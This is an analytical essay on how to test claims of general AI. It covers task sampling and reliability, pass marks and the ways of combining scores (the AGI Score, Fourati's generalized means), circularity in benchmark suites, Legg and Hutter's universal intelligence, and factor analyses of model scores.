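Schools met this problem when they began to replace multiple-choice questions with practical tasks. Each task took much longer, so pupils did fewer, and testers needed to know how much a pupil's score depended on which tasks came up. The standard way to measure this is generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s. It treats a score as one of many that the same person could have received with different tasks, graders or days, and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

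In the simplest design, everyone does the same *n* tasks, and the reliability of their average score is:

*reliability = V(person) / (V(person) + V(person × task) / n)*

*V(person)* is the variance in people's average levels across the universe of tasks. *V(person × task)* is the variance due to luck and to different people doing well on different tasks. If reliability is close to 1, a fresh set of tasks would put people in nearly the same order, while if it is close to 0, the order would be mostly chance.

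Suppose *V(person × task)* is four times *V(person)*, so the reliability of a single task is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. With 16 tasks, the 4 shrinks to 4/16, or 0.25, and reliability rises to 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 takes 36 tasks. That last increase of 0.1 requires 20 more tasks, compared with 15 for the increase from 0.2 to 0.8, because each extra task removes less of the error.

When people do practical work, their score on a single task is often unreliable. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Richard Shavelson, Gail Baxter and Xiaohong Gao (1993) studied schoolchildren's results on mathematics problems and hands-on science investigations, such as finding out which paper towel soaks up the most water. The choice of tasks was the main source of error. Trained graders mostly agreed on how to score a piece of work, but a child who did well at one investigation often did badly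 at the next. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that a reliable score would take a large number of tasks. They also found that testing methods were not interchangeable, since a child could do well in front of an observer and badly on a computer simulation of the same experiment.

This makes it risky to judge AI from a few long, realistic projects. It also suggests that testers should often spend money on more tasks before more graders. GDPval's nine expert comparisons per task make each task's result more precise, but they don't show how well AI would do on tasks outside the suite. Still, the case for extra graders is stronger for GDPval than for the school studies, because GDPval's experts often disagreed.

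The figures for children do not carry over directly to machines. AI systems tend to be more uneven than people, which lowers the reliability of a single task. If it were 0.1 rather than 0.2, a tester would need 36 tasks for a reliability of 0.8 and 81 for 0.9. A fixed pass mark raises the number too. When the aim is to put people in order, an unusually hard set of tasks does no harm because everyone suffers equally. When the aim is to decide whether one system scores above 80%, a hard set can fail a system that an easier set would pass. The formula then needs another term for differences in difficulty:

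*reliability = V(person) / (V(person) + (V(task) + V(person × task)) / n)*

If *V(task)* is twice *V(person)*, and the single-task figure without *V(task)* is still 0.2, the number of tasks needed rises from 16 to 24 and from 36 to 54. Testing people on the same tasks reduces this problem, since a hard set lowers their scores too.

Reliability also depends on how much the test-takers differ from one another. If five models are almost equally good, reliability will be low even when the test measures each one accurately. The margin of error around a system's score is more useful than reliability for judging that system on its own.

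### What counts as one task

Tasks have no natural units, although the calculations so far assume they do. A system's score can therefore change with how the tasks are divided, even when its abilities stay the same. Suppose a system passes six tasks out of ten, a score of 60%. If someone divides each of the six into five smaller tasks, and the system passes them all, its score rises to 30 out of 34, or 88%. If they instead divide each of the four failed tasks into five, and the system fails every part, its score falls to 6 out of 26, or 23%.

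Small changes of this kind could decide the Marcus–Brundage bet. If AI managed everything except the Pulitzer-calibre books and the Oscar-calibre screenplays, it would have done eight of the ten tasks, and Brundage would win. But the books task covers both fiction and non-fiction. If those were separate tasks, AI would have done 8 of 11, or 73%. If Marcus and Brundage had instead merged the film and novel tasks, which both test whether a system can follow a story, AI would have done 7 of 9, or 78%. Both results are below 80%.

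Barnett's four conditions differ even more in size. One requires a score of at least 75% in each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU question set. A system that meets everything except the model-car condition has met three conditions out of four, or 59 out of 60 if each subject is counted separately. It fails either way, because Barnett requires every condition. Under rules like "eight out of ten" or "most tasks", the verdict can depend on how the tasks are divided.

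The number of tasks an AI completes also depends on the standard for completing each one. A market on Manifold, a prediction site, counts Marcus's maths task as done if AI can convert at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post to a large online archive in 2029. The bet requires success on all 20 of 20 papers. A system that converts exactly 75% of proofs would meet the market's standard but would convert all 20 only about once in 300 attempts. To have an even chance, it would need to convert nearly 97% of proofs. The sets of proofs differ slightly, since Marcus and Brundage limit theirs to papers that build on results already in computer-checkable libraries.

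*Hurtling through 2026* shows how a forecaster can deal with this openly by giving an easy and a hard version of the same item. In the easy version, AI turns a one-paragraph request into a game with two hours of play that only has to be as good as the trashiest games on sale. In the hard version, the game can be a text adventure, but it must have at least ten hours of play and be as good as one of the author's favourites. A system that can do only the easy version scores 100% on a list with only that version, 50% on a list with both, and 0% on a list with only the hard one.

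There is no correct way to divide work into tasks, but a tester can reduce how much their choice of division affects the score. They can take the units from an independent inventory such as O\*NET before testing any system, although those units are uneven too. They can also weight tasks by the hours people spend on them. If a task that takes up 10% of a job is then split into five smaller ones, the five together still count for 10%, so the split doesn't change the total score.

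### Working out a number

A tester who has defined the universe of tasks can calculate how many to sample. Suppose the universe is every task in O\*NET that a person could do at a computer, and the tester accepts a margin of error of 5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. For a system that passes about 80% of tasks, a simple random sample needs about 246 tasks. With *n* tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), which falls to 5 points at that sample size.

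A random sample might include very little management or legal work. The tester can avoid this by dividing the universe of tasks into groups (strata) and drawing from each in proportion to its size. This covers every group and usually reduces the error somewhat, but it doesn't give a precise result for each group. Measuring the system's performance to within 5 points in each of ten groups would take 250 tasks per group, or 2,500 in total. At GDPval's rate of about nine hours of expert grading per task, grading one model would take about 22,500 hours, compared with 2,250 for a single overall figure.

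Rare but serious situations need to be sampled separately. If one task in 1,000 is an emergency, a random sample of 250 has a 78% chance of containing none. The ability to learn also needs separate tests, because a system could pass thousands of familiar tasks without being able to learn a new one.

Other common reasons for choosing a number are much weaker. A round number has no statistical meaning, and a large set of questions may cover only a few domains. Marcus and Brundage set their threshold of eight out of ten tasks for a bet, so they needed only a rule that both would accept. Anyone else who uses that threshold to judge whether AGI exists needs another reason for it, and would have to say what the ten tasks are a sample of.

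## Combining the scores and setting the pass mark

After testing a system, the tester has to turn a long list of passes and failures into a verdict. Morris and colleagues "hesitate to specify" what share of the tasks the system must pass.

Their wording suggests several different standards. Their levels require success on "most cognitive tasks". For testing, they would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a benchmark, but they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage". "Most" and "the majority" both start at 51 tasks out of 100, which few people would call a very high percentage. A system that passes 60 tasks out of 100 would qualify under "most" but not under "a very high percentage".

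Morris and colleagues also describe a much stricter test, in which a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at some level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Taken literally, this would disqualify a system that passes 98 tasks and fails two ordinary ones.

"A very high percentage" fits the rest of their argument best. They accept that a system could pass the benchmark and still fail some test nobody has tried, but they expect such failures to be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. That is plausible for a system that has passed 97 tasks out of 100, including new ones the testers added, but not for one that has already failed 49.

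They give two reasons for not requiring 100%. A broad but imperfect system would still have a large impact, and individual people are generally intelligent even though none of them does well at everything. These are good reasons not to require a perfect score, but they don't help in choosing between 95% and 60%. The comparison with people could even support a very low mark, since an ordinary adult would match the median practitioner at only a small fraction of specialised skills.

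### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues score a system out of 10 in each of ten domains and add up the points to get its AGI Score. They count a system as an AGI if it scores 100.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
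| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 19 of those points coming from mathematics, reasoning and auditory processing combined. It did not improve in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

Both scores are now out of date, and comparable scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the score still listed only these two models. The November paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the scores from the original publication. Models have clearly improved since then. Epoch AI's index of overall capability puts GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5. But a single number can't show which of the ten domains improved, so nobody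 can convert it into an AGI Score.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights don't come from CHC theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly distinguishes the theory, which psychologists developed independently of AI, from later decisions about how to adapt, weight and certify the tests for machines.

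Other researchers started from the same theory but chose very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor abilities and divides the other half among cognitive domains. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensory or motor ability would get 50%. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses the same split, but also tries treating sensory and motor ability as a single domain with the same weight as each cognitive domain. With four cognitive domains, that change would raise the same system's score to 80%.

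The weights within the domains matter too. In the AGI Score, planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which is one of ten speed tests worth a point each. A developer could therefore raise a model's score as much by making it move the pointer faster as by making it able to plan a trip.

Hendrycks and colleagues also combine results by different rules in different parts of the score. In science, for example, proficiency in any two of physics, chemistry and biology earns full marks. The third adds nothing, because the aim is to test for an appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. A system that knows no biology could therefore get a perfect AGI Score.

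A system earns points for common sense only if it passes two benchmarks. Besides meeting the 85% mark for physical common sense, it must exceed 80% on a benchmark of moral common sense. A system that gets 95% on the first and 79% on the second earns no points.

The total score is a simple sum of the domain scores, so strengths in some domains can offset weaknesses in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can mislead. A system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and they say this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing each domain's score alongside the total.

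However, the weights don't affect whether a system qualifies at the proposed pass mark of 100, because it needs full marks in every domain whether memory counts for 10% of the total or 40%. The weights do affect how close a system appears to be, and they affect the verdict if someone treats a lower score, such as 90%, as close enough.

### Fourati's stricter averages

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the simple average is the wrong way to measure progress because it lets a system make up for a missing ability with strengths elsewhere. In people, abilities depend on one another, and reasoning, for instance, needs working memory. In engineering, the weakest component often limits the whole machine. Fourati therefore wants a measure that penalises uneven profiles, and uses a family of averages called generalized means:

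*M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)*

Here *s₁* to *sₙ* are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* controls how far strong scores can offset weak ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average (arithmetic mean). At *p* = 0 the formula is undefined, so Fourati uses the value it approaches, the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

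For scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.3 and the harmonic mean is 0.18. For two scores of 0.5, all three means are 0.5. The gap between the means therefore shows how uneven the scores are.

Fourati didn't want to choose a single value of *p*. The final measure averages *M(p)* over all values from −1 to 1. Fourati applied it to an earlier version of the GPT-5 scores, which totalled 58% and seems to have included one more point for working memory. Fourati also considered an imaginary successor that scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. The formulas give these results, with the figures for the successor calculated from the same profile:

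| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Successor with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% | 55% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Fourati's averaged measure | 7% | 24% | 55% |

One modest improvement adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and 39 to the geometric mean. Fourati intended this difference, since improving the weakest area should count for more than improving a strong one.

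But the 16% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would make the product of its ten scores, and therefore its geometric mean, zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other nine scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is about 0.00907. Multiplying that by one millionth and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%.

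| Value used in place of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0 (no replacement) | 0% |
| 0.000001 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 39% |

The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Fourati's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and replacing the zero with one millionth on that scale would give about 10%. The averaged measure has the same problem, since a replacement value of 0.01 would raise it from 24% to about 36%.

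Fourati describes the millionth as the smallest competence that a test could detect, but no memory test is nearly that precise. The AGI Score awards whole points, so a system with a little storage ability could easily get the same zero that GPT-5 got for storage. The difference between a millionth and a hundredth is far too small for these tests to measure, yet it moves the geometric mean by 23 points. Going from a hundredth to 30%, which anyone would notice, moves it by only 16.

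Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that its results are close to scores on some hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 gets 24% on the measure and 58% by the arithmetic mean, and the 24% is closer to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. GPT-4 gets 7% on the measure, close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because a model's benchmark score depends on how hard the builders made the questions. An easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

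Such a strict rule is also a problem when applied to people. Someone blind from birth might get full marks in nine domains and zero for visual processing. Their arithmetic mean would be 90%, their geometric mean 25% if a millionth replaces the zero, and their harmonic mean practically zero. Nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Fourati could reply that blind people get by with help from their other senses and from a society they share with sighted people, but then strengths are making up for a weakness, which the stricter averages penalise.

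Fourati is right that some weaknesses can't be offset. A system that forgets everything overnight will struggle with any job that lasts a month, however good it is at mathematics. But a poor sense of rhythm, which also lowers the AGI Score, would hardly affect an accountant's work. The stricter averages treat every domain as a potential bottleneck, so they are better suited to a list of abilities that nearly all jobs require than to one that includes music.

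### Minimums, compulsory tasks, profiles and levels

The rule for combining scores can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose that one has perfect scores in nine domains and no memory storage, while another scores 85% in all ten:

| Rule | Nine domains at 100%, storage at 0% | All ten domains at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 85% |
| Fourati's averaged measure | 38% | 85% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 85% |

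With a pass mark of 88% on the arithmetic mean, only the system without memory would qualify. If the rule required at least 80% in every domain, only the system with even scores would qualify.

**A minimum in every domain** suits decisions about whether to let a system work alone on varied jobs, because users can't predict which ability a job will need. Driving examiners apply a similar rule when they fail someone who parks perfectly but runs a red light. The AGI Score's pass mark of 100% is the strictest version of this rule. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also reads the "well-educated adult" definition as requiring a match across the whole profile, so an uneven system fails whatever its average.

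Such a rule is a poor way to track progress. As Fourati notes, the score doesn't change until the weakest domain improves, however much the other nine improve. The rule also magnifies test errors. If a system deserves to pass in every domain, and each of the ten tests has an independent 5% chance of failing it by mistake, it will pass all ten about 60% of the time. Testers therefore need either very precise tests or a fair rule for retakes.

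A weaker safeguard is to keep an overall score but add checks on basic abilities. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which grades how independently AI systems can act, recommends adding a small set of CHC-style tests to its benchmark so that shortcuts in one area can't hide a missing ability in another.

**Compulsory tasks** make sense when a few abilities matter much more than the rest. Morris and colleagues single out learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, and they consider the second necessary for safe work with people. A rule could require 85% overall plus a pass on both. This would fail the amnesiac system without failing anyone for a poor sense of rhythm alone. The main difficulty is agreeing on the list, because a critic can always propose adding whatever current systems do worst.

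**A published profile with no total** is the most useful format for people choosing a system. A call centre needs to know how well a system hears and how fast it responds, and a law firm needs to know how well it reads and how often it invents facts, so neither gains much from an average of ten domains. Burnell and colleagues plan to publish a profile that compares a system with people on each of their ten faculties. They still have to calculate an overall score for each faculty, so they must decide how to weight the results within it. A profile should also show how much a system's results vary when it repeats a task.

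A profile can't settle a bet or a contract dispute, because two people can look at the same ten scores and disagree about whether they amount to AGI. Asking whether a system is above the human median in every faculty turns the profile into a test with ten minimum scores.

**Graded levels of generality** avoid a single yes-or-no answer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and propose six levels:

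| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | none |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | none |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks in all domains | none |

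These levels are meant for regulators. A specialised system mostly causes problems in its own field, so the rules for that field may be enough. A general system can spread a fault across many sectors or behave unexpectedly in an unplanned use, which supports broader rules. Generality alone is a poor guide to danger, so it matters that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, goal complexity and the power to affect the world separately. Waymo's car rates below ChatGPT-3.5 for generality but well above it for autonomy and physical impact.

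The levels are less helpful for deciding whether a system is an AGI. G.3 covers everything from a few domains to just under half of them, and it includes both ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet. G.4 is just as wide, ranging from a bare majority of domains to almost all of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also don't specify how good a system must be in a domain for that domain to count. Whether a system reaches G.4 or stays at G.3 therefore depends on how somebody divides the domains and what they count as success in each. A percentage would require the same choices.

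### Who should set the line, and where

Morris and colleagues call the required proportion "an open research question". Research might show, for example, that systems which pass 90% of a suite can do 85% of unfamiliar jobs, while systems which pass 80% can do only 60%. But no experiment can show whether doing 85% of unfamiliar jobs is enough to count as general.

The pass mark would be much easier to choose if ability jumped suddenly at some score, for example if every system above 92% could learn any new job and no system below 92% could. We can't tell from the published AGI Scores whether such a jump exists, because they cover only two models, at 27% and 57%. If there is no such jump, setting the pass mark is like setting a legal blood alcohol limit for drivers. Scientists can measure how the risk of a crash rises with each drink, but lawmakers still have to decide how much risk to allow,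 and countries have chosen different limits.

The right limit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a safety regulator thinks overlooking a general system would be nine times as harmful as a false alarm. It should then act once the chance that a system is general exceeds 10%, because at 10% the expected harm from acting equals the expected harm from waiting. A hospital that wants to leave a system unsupervised may think trusting one that isn't general would be nine times as harmful as overlooking one that is, so it should wait until the chance exceeds 90%. Even if both used the same tests and agreed about every result, the regulator would set a much lower pass mark.

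A developer has an interest in where the pass mark is set, especially if it already knows its system's scores. Given GPT-5's scores, someone who wanted to report rapid progress could use the arithmetic mean and report 58%, while a sceptic could use the harmonic mean and report zero. Publishing the rule, the weights and the pass mark before anyone runs the tests prevents people from choosing them to suit the results, although setting the pass mark still requires judgement.

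## Whether a broad test suite can define generality

A pass mark is only as good as the suite it applies to. Critics argue that no suite can define generality, because a tester has to know what general intelligence involves before choosing the tasks, and the suite was supposed to supply that knowledge. Written out, the argument has three steps:

1. A system is general if it passes a broad suite.
2. A suite is broad if it covers what general intelligence involves.
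3. What general intelligence involves is whatever the suite tests.

Together, these steps make "this system is general" mean only "this system passes this suite". Suppose a suite covers mathematics, programming and essay writing, and a system passes it. A critic points out that the system can't negotiate a price. Someone who accepts all three steps can reply that negotiation isn't in the suite, so it isn't part of general intelligence, and can dismiss any other failure outside the suite in the same way.

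Hardly anyone defends step 3 openly, apart from strict followers of Bridgman. People usually assume it without saying so, as when a test builder collects tasks that seem varied and calls the collection "general", and readers then treat a high score as proof of general ability.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe the same problem in defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all. The digits of pi, for instance, pass the usual tests, although a short program can generate them. Legg and Hutter therefore want to define intelligence clearly first, and then develop tests that people can keep improving.

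### Benchmarks that people called general

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) take the title of *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" to this museum. They set AGI aside, but their argument applies even more strongly to it, since AGI covers more than vision or language.

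ImageNet, for example, is a huge collection of labelled photographs that one of its creators described as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects". Its categories range from particular breeds of dog to "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the images whose origin researchers could trace came from the United States, and about 1% each came from China and India.

The other case is GLUE, a suite of language tasks and the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Its builders informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals, many of which they dropped for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for models to improve. Most of the remaining tasks test whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. None tests how people use language to mean more than they literally say. Microsoft's DeBERTa model could classify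 sentences and pick out answers, but it couldn't write an essay. Yet when it beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues call benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE "samples of convenience" and argue that adding tasks won't fix them. They are right about those two benchmarks. Their broader claim, that no finite dataset can measure general ability, is less convincing. A sample can give information about what it leaves out, which is how a pollster learns about millions of voters from a thousand interviews. But the pollster needs a list of voters to draw from, and GLUE's builders had no equivalent list of language tasks.

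Raji and colleagues also say that builders of a truly general benchmark would choose tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. Hendrycks and colleagues later used CHC theory to choose tasks, and O\*NET offers a systematic list of paid work. Both replace step 3 with a source outside the suite. This reduces the circularity but doesn't quite remove it, since psychologists also chose the tests behind CHC theory.

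The circularity is most harmful when whoever claims to have built an AGI also picks the tasks, since they can then get the result they want. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes fixing the list of domains before anyone sees a system's results and declaring any later change, or else testing the system in conditions it wasn't prepared for. This rule applies regardless of who wrote the list, which seems right because a company can commit to a broad list in advance and an independent body can impose a narrow one.

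### Including every computable task

Another way to stop people from picking tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter tried this in a mathematical definition called *universal intelligence*. In their setup, an agent takes actions in an environment and receives observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and earns a dollar if it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

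An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E*

- *π* is the agent, meaning its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is one environment, such as the coin game or chess.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
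- *V(μ, π)* is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in environment *μ*.
- *K(μ)* is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- *Υ*, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

The weights are necessary because *E* is infinite, and equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence should be preferred. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person predicts 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and predicts 58, but hardly anyone would choose it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence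 and success across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

The formula works well for the example of Deep Blue, which earns a high reward in chess. Chess is only one environment and has a fairly low weight, so a crude program that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can learn something in a vast number of simple environments.

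### The choice returns through the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Calculating *K* therefore requires choosing a *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer with its own programming language. This choice can change which agent scores higher.

Suppose one environment rewards an agent for repeating its last action, and another rewards it for switching. On a machine with a built-in command for repetition, the repeating environment might take 3 bits to describe and the switching one 6, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that always repeats then gets eight times as much credit from these two environments as one that always switches. On a machine with a built-in command for switching, the result is reversed.

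Mathematicians usually reply that changing machines alters *K* by at most the length of a translator, a program that lets one general-purpose machine run programs written for another. This fixed difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of very long strings, but it matters for the weights, because a 20-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition gets the highest possible universal intelligence score. They proved that changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum,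 and can bring the score of any rule that a computer can follow arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter start with an arbitrary rule, such as "always press the left button". They then choose a machine that puts enormous weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no reward ever again once the agent breaks it. They call this permanent zero reward "hell". Under these weights, an agent that presses the left button forever scores as highly intelligent, and one that tries anything else scores very low.

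Nobody would choose such a machine in practice, but the proof shows that the mathematics alone can't rule out the bad machines, and researchers haven't agreed on how to identify the natural ones. Including every task therefore replaces the choice of tasks with a choice of weights, much as someone who defines AGI by paid work has to choose between counting workers and counting wages. The proof doesn't show that two sensible machines would disagree much about real systems.

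Universal intelligence also involves no comparison with people. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well a human would do in complex environments of this kind, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from human senses. They wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might outscore us. An employer would learn little from that result. No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

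### What the impossibility results prove

Some critics go further and argue that nothing could be general. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning methods do equally well on average when every possible problem is weighted equally.

Suppose a system sees four photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and must label a fifth. Either label for the fifth is consistent with the first four. If every set of five labels is equally likely, any method, including a coin toss, will be right half the time. A learner that studies the animals' ears does better only because real labels follow patterns.

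This proves that nobody can be good at learning in general without assuming something about which problems will come up. It doesn't prove that broad ability is impossible in our world, where most of those equally weighted problems never arise. People learn languages, trades and card games with the same brain. Legg and Hutter point out that the theorems don't apply to their measure, which gives problems unequal weights. The theorems also don't apply to "most cognitive tasks that people do", because that definition doesn't require success on arbitrary labels.

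*The Relativity of AGI* uses the no-free-lunch argument and adds several theorems. One states that whether a system counts as an AGI can depend on the task distribution, which is how much weight each task gets. The proof takes a task the system does well and one it does badly, then puts all the weight on one or the other. This is correct, but we can still judge a system against a distribution we specify. The same proof would show that nobody is a good driver in an absolute sense, since we could always judge them only on the one manoeuvre they get wrong, yet we can still license drivers if we specify the roads.

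The paper presents another theorem as showing that "arbitrarily small" changes to the distribution can make an AGI stop qualifying. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it requires a change larger than the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If a definition allows failures on 10% of tasks and a system fails on 4%, disqualifying the system requires moving more than 6% of the total weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails. An arbitrarily small change is enough only when the system is already at the pass mark.

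The paper also proves that no program can inspect the code of any possible system and always decide correctly whether it is an AGI. A tester can still try one system on a few hundred tasks and report the result with a margin of error, just as examiners test people without inspecting their brains.

It is still useful to require anyone claiming generality to say which tasks the claim covers and how those tasks are weighted. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes that claims without this information are undefined, but I see no reason to think that claims that include it are also undefined.

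### How thermometers escaped the same circle

Early scientists faced a similar circular problem when measuring temperature. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks gives correct temperatures only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check that, they needed to know the temperature at each mark, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when he varied the density of the air inside. That gave him a reason to prefer air without first knowing the true temperature. Temperature readings then gained a second kind of support because they predicted things that nobody had used to build the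 thermometers, such as the pressure of steam in a boiler.

We could come to trust test suites in the same two ways. If people built several suites from different sources, such as job inventories and theories of the mind, and the suites produced the same results, we would have some reason to think they were measuring one thing. The suites must really differ, because two similar ones can agree by sharing the same errors, as two thermometers made from the same glass can. So far the evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on GDPval's public tasks but lower on Mercor's private ones and on the Remote Labor Index.

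Regnault's method worked because temperature is a single quantity. Generality may instead be several abilities, and a system could have some without the others. In that case, test suites built in good faith may keep giving conflicting results however much they are refined.

A stronger test is whether a suite's results predict performance on other kinds of work. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, argues that the results of psychological tests can be shown to correlate with performance on future tests, but gives no data for AI. A proper study would use a suite to predict each system's results on kinds of work that the suite leaves out, and publish the predictions before running the tests. It should also compare these predictions with a simple alternative, such as guessing from a model's release date. Newer models tend to be better at most things,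 so a suite that predicts no better than release date adds little information.

### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

If a single general ability lay behind AI systems' test results, a small suite could predict how they would do on many other tests. Several researchers have used factor analysis to look for such an ability. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from the GLUE leaderboard, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variance in scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gilles Gignac, 2024) also found a strong general factor, across 591 models and 12 tests. But in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and three co-authors found that three factors explained the results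 of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. They interpreted these factors as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

The 85% figure depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose that half the models are small, averaging 20% on every test, and half are large, averaging 80%. Within each half, scores vary by about 10 points from test to test with no pattern. Across the whole sample, any two tests will still correlate at 0.9, because the gap between small and large models is much larger than the variation within each half. With ten such tests, one factor would account for about 91% of the variance, even though there would be no general factor among the large models alone.

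Training scale could produce much of the real result in this way. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the general factor. Size is only part of scale, since models also train on different amounts of data. Public leaderboards also contain many slightly modified versions of the same few models, so 1,232 entries provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

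A defender can reply that if extra training reliably improves everything together, a good score on ten tests is evidence of a good score on an eleventh, whatever the reason. This is fair for models built in the usual way, but we can't rely on it for a system that a developer has trained heavily on the ten tests, or for one with a new design.

Even a perfect factor wouldn't establish generality, because correlations show which systems do better than others, not whether any of them does well. If four systems scored 60, 70, 80 and 90 out of 100 on a suite, and 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 100 at running a meeting, the correlation would be perfect, but all four would be hopeless at running meetings. To support a claim of generality, a suite has to predict the *level* of performance on tasks outside it.

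The AIQ Benchmark of Galatzer-Levy and colleagues reports general improvement across six Gemini models, but also a lasting imbalance. The odds of a correct answer rose more than fifty-fold, but reasoning about pictures still lagged behind reasoning in words. A factor analysis of such models might well find a strong general factor simply because the later models beat the earlier ones at nearly everything.

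### Measuring generality by difficulty

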